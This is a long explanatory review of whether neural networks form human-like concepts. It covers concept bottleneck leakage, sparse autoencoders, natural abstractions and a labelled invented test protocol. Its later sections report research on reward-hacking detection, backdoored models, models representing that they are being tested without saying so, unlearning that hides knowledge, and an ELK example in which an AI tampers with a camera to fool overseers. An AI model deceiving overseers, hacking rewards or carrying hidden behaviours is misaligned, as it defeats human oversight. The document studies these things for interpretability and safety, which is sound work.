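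Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as

[I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, I(ĉ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the model's score for a concept removes, and I(c; y) is how much the true concept removes. Negative values count as zero, and the results are averaged over all the concepts. With four equally common kinds of object, H(y) is 2 bits. If the true colour removes 1 bit and the model's score for colour removes 2, the leakage for colour is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A second measure compares how much two concepts' scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts reveal about each other.

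Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both got nearly all the concepts and answers right. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true concepts, one model did as well as an f trained on true concepts from the start. The other, trained with a tenth as much weight on the concepts, did 67 percentage points worse.

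They also describe how leakage could harm a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the score for aggressiveness might come to encode it. A doctor who corrected that score would unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

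*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes another way to measure leakage, which is to compare how well a model's scores for irrelevant concepts predict the answer with how well the true values of those concepts predict it. But a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest leakage score (0.0017, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck) scored low because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

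### The cost of closing the leak

A hard bottleneck rounds every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the example, blue cubes and blue spheres would both score 1, so f could no longer tell them apart. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared hard bottlenecks with soft ones, which pass on unrounded scores or longer lists of numbers. The table gives the range of accuracy across three models of each type.

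| Pictures | Hard bottleneck | Soft bottleneck | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with attributes as concepts | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part, with parts of objects as concepts | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet, with parts of objects as concepts | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

The hard models for PartImageNet identified the parts with 98% accuracy, so poor recognition of the concepts doesn't explain their failure. The dataset has only 40 kinds of part for 158 categories, and many categories share the same parts. Even a model given the true parts reached about 12% accuracy. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the part names don't describe.

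For birds, closing the leak barely reduced accuracy. This may be weaker evidence that the attributes are sufficient than it seems, because the model may not detect them one by one. In Koh and colleagues' version of the data, all birds of a species have the same attribute labels. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then output its list of attributes, from which f would recover the species. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 species, so 112 are more than enough to encode the species.

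Alshami and colleagues found signs of this using pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, below chance. If a model has memorised a list of attributes for each species, its score for "crest" measures something closer to whether the bird looks like a cardinal than whether it has a crest.

Concept accuracy also needs to be compared with simple guessing. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) tested a model that judges pain in sheep from eight facial scores. The model got 80.1% of the facial concepts right, but always guessing the most common state of each part of the face would have got 86.9%. It detected some rare signs of pain that such guessing would miss. Its pain judgements scored 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.609 for a model without the bottleneck.

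### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, so many newer systems use a language model to propose the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a common method. The language model suggests concepts for each category, and CLIP, the model trained on images with captions, scores how well each concept fits each picture. A new layer learns to predict those scores from another network's activations, and a final layer uses the predicted scores to choose the category.

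These systems can be accurate even when the concepts are meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with terms from Roman law, and then with random strings of letters. The model still classified over 85% of pictures from 100 categories correctly. Both of its layers only computed weighted sums. If h is the list of activations, W_c the weights that produce the concept scores and W_f the weights that produce the answer, then

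W_f(W_c h) = (W_f W_c)h

The two layers can therefore act as a single layer that classifies the activations directly, whatever the concepts are.

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which made the choice of concepts matter. Random strings then did about 25 percentage points worse than relevant concepts, but were still about 60% accurate, where guessing would give 1%. A picture's similarity to thousands of meaningless strings apparently contains a good deal of information about what is in it. Much of a soft bottleneck's accuracy may therefore not depend on what its concepts mean.

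They also trained the restricted model to imitate the answers of an unrestricted one, which reduced the cost of the bottleneck.

| Task and network | With the bottleneck | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Kinds of place, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| 100 kinds of object, best combination of networks | 96.1% | 96.6% |

The half-point difference in the last row would be strong evidence for human concepts if the scores didn't leak. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to check these models for leakage.

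A model can use human concepts without a fixed list of them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with a written description of the picture and reports accuracy competitive with that of other methods. This suggests that some of the usual loss of accuracy comes from the list and not from human language. The test is informative only if the descriptions don't simply name the category.

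### Human concepts and sparse features

Some concept bottleneck models use items from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and name them afterwards. Whether these models use human concepts depends on how well the dictionary items match human concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares the two sets geometrically. Sparse autoencoders and bottlenecks trained on human concepts both give each concept a direction in activation space and combine the directions with non-negative weights. All the points these combinations can reach form a cone.

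Suppose "round" is the direction (1, 0) and "blue" is (0, 1). Their cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which includes "blue sphere" at (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary with only "round" and "blue sphere" has a narrower cone that leaves out "blue". The closest point to "blue" in this cone is (0.5, 0.5), which has half the squared length of "blue", so the dictionary's coverage of "blue" is 0.5.

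Rocchi and colleagues trained bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders on three vision networks, using bird photographs and the large ImageNet collection. The activations of the dictionary items predicted the bottleneck's concept scores well, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.96. But individual items rarely matched individual concepts, with an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.35 between an item and the human concepts most similar to it. The dictionary therefore largely contained the information behind the human concepts, but usually spread it over several items. Some of the mismatch is expected, because the dictionary also describes things that aren't on the human list.

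The study also shows why such comparisons need a baseline. Untrained dictionaries had much higher coverage (0.65–0.91) than trained ones (0.01–0.25), probably because combinations of random directions can reach almost anything. On ImageNet, the untrained dictionaries predicted the human concept scores far less well than the trained ones, with an R² of 0.20–0.32. On the bird data the difference was smaller, and one untrained dictionary reached 0.85.

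### A language model with named and unnamed concepts

A language model has to deal with so many subjects that no short list of concepts would do. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, around more than 33,000 named concepts. An automated system extracted these from millions of documents. Just before the model predicts words, a concept module splits its activations into three parts:

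h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for a much larger set of concepts that nobody has named. The third, ε, is what remains after subtracting both sums. Because the last step is linear, the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because of that difference in training, this comparison can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale.

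These results don't show that human concepts are enough for language, because the model can use the unnamed parts too. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to its word scores, but this figure doesn't show how much came from each. A more direct test would remove u and ε and measure how much worse the predictions become. Madsen and colleagues included the unnamed concepts because they expected a fixed list to miss some of what the model needs.

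### What the cost says about human concepts

If human concepts contained everything useful, a bottleneck without leakage should reduce accuracy only slightly. The x-ray and bird results fit this prediction, but both tasks make such a result more likely. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so a model that detects them has nearly all the information that determines the grade. The bird attributes are features that people use to tell species apart.

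The large losses on pictures of objects are equally weak evidence against human concepts. A list of parts leaves out colour, texture and size, which are also human concepts, and PartImageNet's list is too short. Pascal-Part has four times as many concepts as categories, so a short list is a less obvious explanation for its loss. But Alshami and colleagues report that hard bottlenecks are also difficult to train, which may account for some of the loss.

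Researchers could add concepts to the list while keeping the scores hard, and see whether the loss of accuracy disappears. If it remained after they had added every relevant concept they could think of, that would suggest the network uses something people haven't named. They would have to compare each list with an equally long list of arbitrary distinctions, because enough of those can also identify a category.

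Even if a bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, that would not show whether a network would form the same concepts without being made to. Koh and colleagues' standard network, which was trained only to name species, offers some evidence. Linear probes of its activations got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Simple probes could therefore recover much of the information about human attributes from a network that was never trained on them, but the network had less of this information than the bottleneck models did.

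## How the hypothesis could be tested

Concept bottleneck models show how well a network can work with human concepts, but not whether it would have formed them by itself. Much of the other evidence would look the same whichever view is right, because it comes from models trained on human data. How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how strongly each view predicted it:

odds after = odds before × P(result | view 1) / P(result | view 2)

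Suppose the chance of finding the concept "dog" in a language model is 99% under one view and 98% under the other (these numbers are invented). Finding it would multiply the odds in favor of the first view by only about 1.01. If the chances of finding separate plants in a network that has only ever received sensor readings are 80% under the first view and 20% under the second, finding them would multiply those odds by four.

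Researchers also have to specify in advance which claim they are testing, because "AI systems learn natural concepts" can mean several things. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that simple summaries predict the world well, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that only one good set of summaries exists. The success of science supports the first claim, but competing schools within a science seem to count against the second. A test of the second needs a stated threshold for how many parts must match and how closely, so that a result could show the hypothesis to be false.

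### What a fair test requires

The parts have to come from the network and not from a list of human concepts, or researchers will find only what they look for. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, came close to this with two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They trained a probe to decide only whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, a place or a date. The probe had 32 internal classes and accepted a phrase if any of them responded strongly:

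P(entity) = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ · h))

h contains the phrase's activations, wᵢ contains the weights for class i, and σ converts the total into a probability. Nobody specified what the classes should mean, but training rewarded the probe for using many classes and for assigning each phrase clearly to one.

In ELMo, people formed a distinct group, while in BERT they were grouped with countries and nationalities. In both models, numbers up to about seven were grouped with words like "third", apart from larger numbers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with linguists' labels, BERT's classes scored 0.48, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on the labels and 0.23 for putting everything in one class. The agreement is modest, but Michael and colleagues point out that a familiar category is stronger evidence when the probe wasn't given it in advance. Researchers still chose the yes-or-no question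 used to train the probe, so the method only partly meets the requirement.

A rotated description of the activations carries as much information as the original, so a test that tries only the human description will favour that description by default. Suppose researchers check whether editing one part of a network that draws grey discs changes only one property of the picture. The test will favour whichever pair of properties they count, whether that is size and brightness or two mixtures of them, such as their sum and difference. Only evidence about how the network itself works can decide between the two descriptions. Researchers could damage small groups of weights and record which predictions fail together before checking which description fits the pattern of failures.

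Sometimes researchers can find a network's parts only after changing the axes they use to describe its activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of items have the same relation, for example whether the items match in both pairs. Researchers could not find the steps of the expected algorithm in any groups of neurons, but they found them after translating the activations into other axes. With a complicated enough translation, researchers could find almost anything, so they must limit the permitted translations in advance and apply the same limits when they test rival descriptions.

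Comparing a trained network with null baselines, such as an untrained network or the raw input, keeps researchers from crediting training with structure that came from the data or the method. For sensor data, Li and colleagues point to a theorem by Floris Takens. If n numbers describe a system's state, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity usually contain a smooth copy of the whole state. For a pond whose behaviour depends on three quantities, seven readings of its temperature could be enough. A network that only stored those readings might seem to have discovered the other two quantities. Text poses a similar problem because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so a map found inside a language model may have come directly from those counts.

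A part also has to affect what the network does, because in a space with many dimensions some direction will track some fact about the world by chance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes this requirement in its definition of planning, under which a model plans a word only if an internal representation of the word causes the model to produce it and also affects the text before it. In some Qwen-3 language models, for example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a".

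Even a part that the network uses may work in only one setting. For example, the network might have one counter for bricks and another for apples. Li and colleagues call a world model local if it applies to only some states of the world, and they suspect that no one will find a broader one in general-purpose systems. To test whether a part is a reusable concept, researchers have to edit it in settings they didn't use to find it and check whether the effect is the same.

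Removing text and photographs from the training data makes it harder to mistake copying for convergence, but people still choose the sensors, a limitation that the 2026 essay *An Ontology of Representations* emphasises. Researchers can't avoid this choice, but they can vary it by training some networks on data from sensors similar to human senses and others on data from very different sensors.

The test also needs networks at several levels of ability, because a match at one level could be temporary, like the consistent concept directions that Yang and colleagues saw appear and then fade. Researchers should measure ability on new data. A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* describes a model that reached 97% accuracy by memorising its training texts but learned nothing that transferred to new ones. When trained on a collection too large to memorise, a model of the same design reached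 only 43% accuracy but grouped passages from unfamiliar novels sensibly.

### Wentworth's programme

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes an experiment for each of the hypothesis's three sub-claims. To test abstractability, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information about one part is relevant far away. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognise the summaries that carry this information. To test convergence, they would train different systems in a simulated world with known abstractions and look inside the systems for those abstractions.

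Wentworth eventually wants to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and presents them in a standard form. The final test would be to run it on the real world and see whether people recognise the abstractions it finds. A reviewer objected that the proposal didn't explain what would count as success or failure. One commenter suggested plotting how much distant information a summary captures against its number of dimensions. A sharp bend in the curve, if there is one, would suggest a natural number of dimensions for the summary.

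The first obstacle was computation. If each of 100 patches of wood in a chair can be in ten states, a full table of their joint probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth had a method for linear systems and planned to extend it by treating small regions of more complicated systems as linear. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth explains that this failed because chaos determines which information survives over long distances, and a small region alone doesn't show what chaos will erase.

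The work produced what Wentworth calls the telephone theorem. As information passes through more and more layers of a system, it is eventually either conserved perfectly or lost completely, and only quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system can carry the information that survives. Searching for these quantities is hard, but much easier than calculating with the full table.

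Wentworth also ran a rough test on small networks that generate images of handwritten digits. When two networks produced nearly the same image, roughly the same changes to it were easy to make in both. Distant parts of an image also depended on the same few internal directions. These results fit the hypothesis, but Wentworth hadn't derived the predictions carefully from the theory. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor for changing natural latents inside an image generator. It worked poorly, and they learned little from it.

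In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes two ways forward. One is to start from physical systems and find which summaries suit them. The other is to start from networks of different designs and look for what they represent in common. The second would require researchers to work out how networks store patterns without knowing beforehand which patterns are there, a problem Wentworth considers wide open. A survey of AI safety research estimates, in its entry on *Natural Abstractions*, that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this area.

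### Checking a variable that someone has already found

A more modest test checks whether a variable in a network is a natural latent, meaning that it explains the dependence between two parts of the world and can be inferred from either part alone. In a made-up example, a network that predicts garden sensor readings has one variable for rain and another for temperature. Readings from the garden's north and south halves share 1.5 bits of information. Once we know whether it is raining, they still share 0.9 bits, because both halves have the same temperature. Once we also know the temperature, they share only 0.1 bits.

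Rain alone fails the check, although it is a good concept, but rain and temperature together nearly pass. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem limits how uncertain rain and temperature can be, given a person's description of the weather. If each half of the garden on its own determines both to within 0.1 bits, and the description leaves 0.1 bits of the dependence between the halves unexplained, the limit is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 bits.

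The check doesn't separate rain from temperature. *The Plan* suggests looking for components that are natural latents over other parts of the system. Two thermometers under a roof, for example, both respond to the temperature but hardly at all to the rain. Researchers still have to choose these parts, and their choice could favour human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell don't check whether the conditions hold in a trained network.

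Li and colleagues' definition of a world model is easier to apply, and researchers have already shown that the Othello network meets several of its conditions by probing and editing the network's internal representation of the board. Because the network also relies on many narrow rules, its world model fits the definition only approximately and explains only part of its behaviour. Li and colleagues also define a causally complete world model, which determines the network's output by itself. They think researchers may find one in networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition, but probably not in ChatGPT.

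This definition starts from a world model that a person has chosen, so a network can pass even if a different description of it that nobody thought of would pass equally well.

### A protocol with invented numbers

A single study could combine these requirements by extending the example of the garden sensors. All the numbers in this protocol are invented.

Researchers could put sensors in randomly chosen positions at 600 sites, from farmland to tundra, and train neural networks only to predict the next readings, with no text, photographs or labels. Half of the networks would receive light, sound and temperature readings similar to what people sense. The other half would receive readings of infrared, ground vibration, electric fields and airborne chemicals. For each of these two sets of sensors, the researchers would train networks of four sizes, with ten of each size starting from different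 random weights. They would keep 100 sites out of the training data.

Before training, the researchers publish their methods, their thresholds and the predictions of each view. They also try their extraction methods on networks whose parts they already know. Dhimoila and colleagues ran a similar check on artificial data in which some factors were shared by two sources and others belonged to only one. If the methods miss known parts, failing to find parts in the sensor networks would be weak evidence that there are none.

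The researchers then extract candidate parts with two methods. They keep a candidate if it recurs in most of the ten networks, editing it changes the predictions consistently, and the edit still works at the 100 new sites. In the largest networks, 300 of 2,000 candidates meet all three criteria, compared with ten in untrained networks.

People from five communities, such as reindeer herders, rice farmers and office workers, visit some of the sites and do the odd-one-out task with moments they experienced there. The researchers infer each community's concepts from these choices and from interviews. Using only one culture would be misleading. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge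 for emergencies. If researchers compared a network only with Western sailors, they might mistake a concept like the navigators' for an alien one.

The natural latent theorem guarantees a translation but not a short one, so the researchers also measure length. For each part, they look for the shortest expression in one community's concepts that predicts the part accurately at new sites. If the community has 1,024 concepts, it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to specify one. Choosing among four connecting words, such as "and" and "or", takes 2 bits, so

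length = 10 × (number of concepts) + 2 × (number of connecting words)

In the world of cubes and spheres, "blue" takes 10 bits. Oddness translates to "(blue and cube) or (red and sphere)", which takes 46 bits: 10 for each of the four concept words and 2 for each of the three connectives. The researchers record the shortest translation among the five communities. They also repeat the search with shuffled data, because a long enough expression can fit almost anything.

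Software might help propose translations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that describes a language model's activations in words without labelled examples. A similar tool for this protocol would have to describe networks that had never received any language.

The table shows one possible outcome for the networks with unfamiliar sensors.

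| Network or comparison | Variation in new readings predicted | Parts that match a single concept | Parts that need over 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 52% | 18% | 61% |
| Second | 71% | 31% | 42% |
| Third | 85% | 43% | 27% |
| Largest | 93% | 46% | 29% |
| Largest, with shuffled data | – | 3% | 90% |
| One community's concepts in another's terms | – | 64% | 8% |

The rise from 18% to 43% would support convergence, since the networks improved without human descriptions. But the match then levels off well below the 64% between human communities, and the parts with long translations would help to explain why. These parts probably reflect something in the world that people haven't named if networks with human-like sensors have them too. If only the networks with unfamiliar sensors have them, the parts probably reflect the sensors. The researchers could also try to teach these parts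 to people, as other researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts.

The same data could test a stronger claim that Wentworth argues for in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. In his view, one person may distinguish more kinds of snow than another, but two people won't have intuitive notions of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. If the same holds for networks, their versions of "wet soil" should fall into a few tight groups. A smooth spread of slightly different versions would count against the claim.

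### Which results would favour which view

The predictions have to cover three views: that good models of the world end up with human concepts, that concepts depend on an observer's needs, senses and data, and that training often doesn't produce cleanly separated parts.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of sensor lead to the same parts, and more of these match human concepts as ability rises | Convergence on human concepts |
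| Both kinds of sensor lead to the same parts, but many still need long translations in the strongest networks | Convergence among networks, but not on human concepts |
| Each kind of sensor leads to its own parts, and the difference persists as ability rises | Dependence on needs, senses and data |
| Only the networks with human-like sensors have mostly human concepts | Dependence on needs, senses and data |
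| Methods that find known parts in other networks find few reusable parts here, at any level of ability | No cleanly separated parts |
| Untrained networks match human concepts just as well | Ambiguous: the matches may come from the data or the method |
| The match with human concepts rises and then falls | Ambiguous: the strongest networks may have new concepts, or the extraction methods may work less well on them |
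| The two kinds of sensor lead to increasingly similar parts, but large differences remain | Ambiguous: the differences may disappear with more ability or may be permanent |
| No network has a part for "weed" | Ambiguous: both the first and second views expect this if nothing in the data depends on what gardeners want |

### From present models to much stronger ones

Even a clear result would apply most directly to networks no stronger than the ones tested. In the invented outcome, the shares that match a single concept (18%, 31%, 43% and 46%) fit a curve that levels off near 50%, but they also fit one that is about to fall as networks outgrow human concepts. Researchers could forecast the result for the next size of network before training it. Several correct forecasts would justify some trust in the next one, but much less in a forecast for a system far stronger than those tested.

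Some internal structures are also hard to find in small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that the ability to plan words ahead increased with model size in Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger networks may contain human concepts that are missing from today's networks, as well as structures that resemble no human concept.

A commenter on *The Plan* suggests why some structures might appear late. Training changes a network in small steps, so it finds a mechanism easily only if the pieces are useful along the way. The commenter estimates that if k pieces are useless until all are in place, training needs about e^(ck) steps to find them, for some constant c. By this untested estimate, ten times as much training would add only about 2.3/c pieces to the largest mechanism training could find. New concepts would then appear gradually, unless a different training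 method allowed larger jumps.

Stronger systems may also work at scales where people have little experience. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that the physical theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly, so more data might lead to a patchwork of representations instead of a single one. If so, a system could agree with people about gardens but use unfamiliar concepts for molecules, and data about gardens would not reveal them. Researchers should therefore also run such tests in areas such as chess, where AI systems already outperform people.

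Some concepts may be too large for a person to hold in mind, but people can sometimes use a concept even when its full translation is long. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of the pattern that trees' DNA sequences have in common. Nobody could memorise it, but people can refer to it and reason about its properties. Tests of stronger systems should therefore record both the length of a concept's full translation and whether a short phrase is enough to pick the concept out.

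The sensor protocol would provide little evidence about concepts that depend on human minds. Another commenter on *The Plan* expects love and humour to be less natural concepts for an AI than for people, because they depend on how a mind works. To test this, researchers would need data from places where people live. They would also need to check whether the network represents what people feel or only how they behave.

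## What the answer means for understanding and controlling AI systems

When parts of a model match human concepts, people can use those parts to read what the model represents, detect harmful content, change one behaviour without disturbing others and state a goal using concepts the model also has. Researchers already try to read, detect and edit concepts in current language models, and their results give some idea of how much a partial match helps. Stating goals this way is still mostly theoretical.

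### What a match makes easier

Suppose a robot handles the cubes and spheres, and its owner wants it to leave blue objects alone. If the robot's network stores shape and colour as separate numbers, with 1 for blue and 0 for red, the owner can read one number to see whether the network has classified an object as blue. A filter can stop the robot's arm whenever that number exceeds 0.5. An engineer can make the network treat a red object as blue by adding 1 to the number, without changing the stored shape. A different goal, collecting blue objects, can be written as the sum of that number over everything the robot has collected.

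If the network stores shape and oddness instead, blue cubes are at (0, 1), blue spheres at (1, 0), red cubes at (0, 0) and red spheres at (1, 1). A common way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. For blue, both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is zero and the method finds no direction. Adding (0, 1) turns a red cube blue, but it moves a red sphere to (1, 2), which represents no object. The owner can still detect blue objects, and state the goal, by checking whether the two numbers differ. A mismatch therefore doesn't rule out control, but someone has to find the translation first, and in a large model it could be very long.

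Changing one behaviour cleanly also requires that its mechanism be separate from others and have no duplicates that an edit could miss. An edit can also change other behaviours, and this is hard to notice. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, point out that no general method exists for detecting the unintended side effects of further training, and propose comparing a model's sparse features before and after the change to look for them. Belinkov, in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, presents interventions on selected neurons that remove sensitive information or a harmful behaviour, but says the field needs automation to get beyond simple tasks.

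### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Probes and sparse autoencoders must be trained. In their second study, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a language model's own neurons could serve the same purpose without labels or extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their meaning, using the passages that most activate each neuron, an automated description of the neuron, and the words the J-lens associates with its output.

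To detect harmful text, one can then watch the chosen neurons' activations. To steer the model, one adds a neuron's fixed output vector v to the activations h:

h′ = h + c × v

The neuron's activation normally determines c, but in steering a researcher sets c directly. Shone and Dunlap also found in their first study that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the effect of adding its vector doesn't depend heavily on the layer.

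The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods. Someone who has good labels should probably use them, and neurons are most useful for a kind of harm that nobody has labelled yet. The steering result is better evidence of a match with human concepts than the detection result, because the neurons were chosen for what they seemed to mean and pushing along their vectors changed the text accordingly.

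Sparse autoencoders have done worse in such comparisons. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared them with prompting, further training, probes and other methods, and found that even simple baselines were better at steering. Appapogu and colleagues found no way of editing activations that consistently beat a plain request in the prompt. These results are weaker evidence against shared concepts than they may seem, because a prompt works only if the model can connect its words to something it represents. But a prompt can't replace an internal check, because a developer who suspects that a model is ignoring instructions learns little by giving it another one.

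Trained probes have had more success as detectors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as by finding the answer key. The probes detect this signal with little enough computation to monitor models in real time. As with any probe, detecting the signal doesn't show that the network has a separate part for cheating.

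A direction that detects something may also be useless for changing it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along a probe direction built from six questions that had earlier helped to detect such models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

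Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that steering a model harder along a direction does not always produce more of the same concept, and that adding two directions does not always combine their concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. One of these tasks was writing text with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one.

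Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that directions found by averaging or by an autoencoder behave the same way. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to call those directions more natural, and accepts that some directions may be linear. Either way, an engineer who has tested an edit at one strength, or two edits separately, still has to test the strength or combination they will use.

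### Auditing a model after further training

Developers often train a finished model further, which can introduce behaviours they don't know about. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such a model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, some had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data, and some had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of the methods needed only the models' weights.

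Further training reportedly reuses functions that neurons already had. If this holds generally, labels made for the original model's neurons will remain useful after each update, and an auditor won't have to start again. But models trained narrowly to have one flaw may be easier to audit than models that acquire a flaw during broad training on many tasks.

OpenAI has described a similar procedure that uses sparse autoencoder features. It selects the features whose activations differ most between two models, then steers with each one and has a language model grade the resulting text. Steering with every feature would take too much compute, so the procedure can miss a feature that causes the behaviour if its activation differs little between the models. It also requires two closely related models to compare.

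Natural language autoencoders, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describe a language model's activations in words, without needing a second version of the model for comparison. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this down. AI agents given these descriptions also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

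The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. Where the model's concepts don't match human ones, part of the activations may have no good description in words. The description can then omit that part, which makes the reconstruction somewhat worse, and an auditor who reads only the text won't see what is missing.

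Internal comparisons can also correct a false impression of safety. Some developers use "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score on a test of that knowledge does not prove it is gone.

### Finding a human concept in a different ontology

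All these tools work best when the concept is easy to find. Ontology identification is the problem of finding a human concept in a system that may divide the world differently. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with a machine that has to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise because diamond is carbon in which each atom is bound to four others.

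Suppose programmers who know chemistry but no nuclear physics build this machine. Its world model represents each carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The programmers define the goal as the number of 6s bound to exactly four other 6s. Then the machine learns that atoms have nuclei. A person would conclude that carbon "really" means a nucleus with six protons and would go on wanting diamonds. But the machine has no instructions for transferring the goal to the new model, which may contain no 6s.

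Preventing the machine from changing its model doesn't solve the problem. Arbital describes a machine that can only imagine universes made of indivisible atoms. Its simplest explanation for the results of nuclear experiments would be that it lives in a simulation of nuclear physics, run on an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

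Even a good translation between an AI's concepts and human ones leaves some decisions to make. Once the AI's world model includes neutrons, the AI has to classify carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, as carbon or as something else. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Even if people knew all the facts about the chimpanzee's brain, they would still have to decide how much weight to give those facts.

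*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a system to do the translating could go wrong. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A sophisticated plan might produce a good video by tampering with the camera. The AI must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video, so the developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is going on.

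The reporter could learn to translate the system's model into human concepts. For example, the system might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The reporter would find the point that contains the diamond and name the place. Alternatively, the reporter could learn to predict what a person would conclude from watching the video. Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reporter a direct translator and the second a human simulator.

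| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A skilled thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | "It's there" is false, so "It's gone" | "It's there" |

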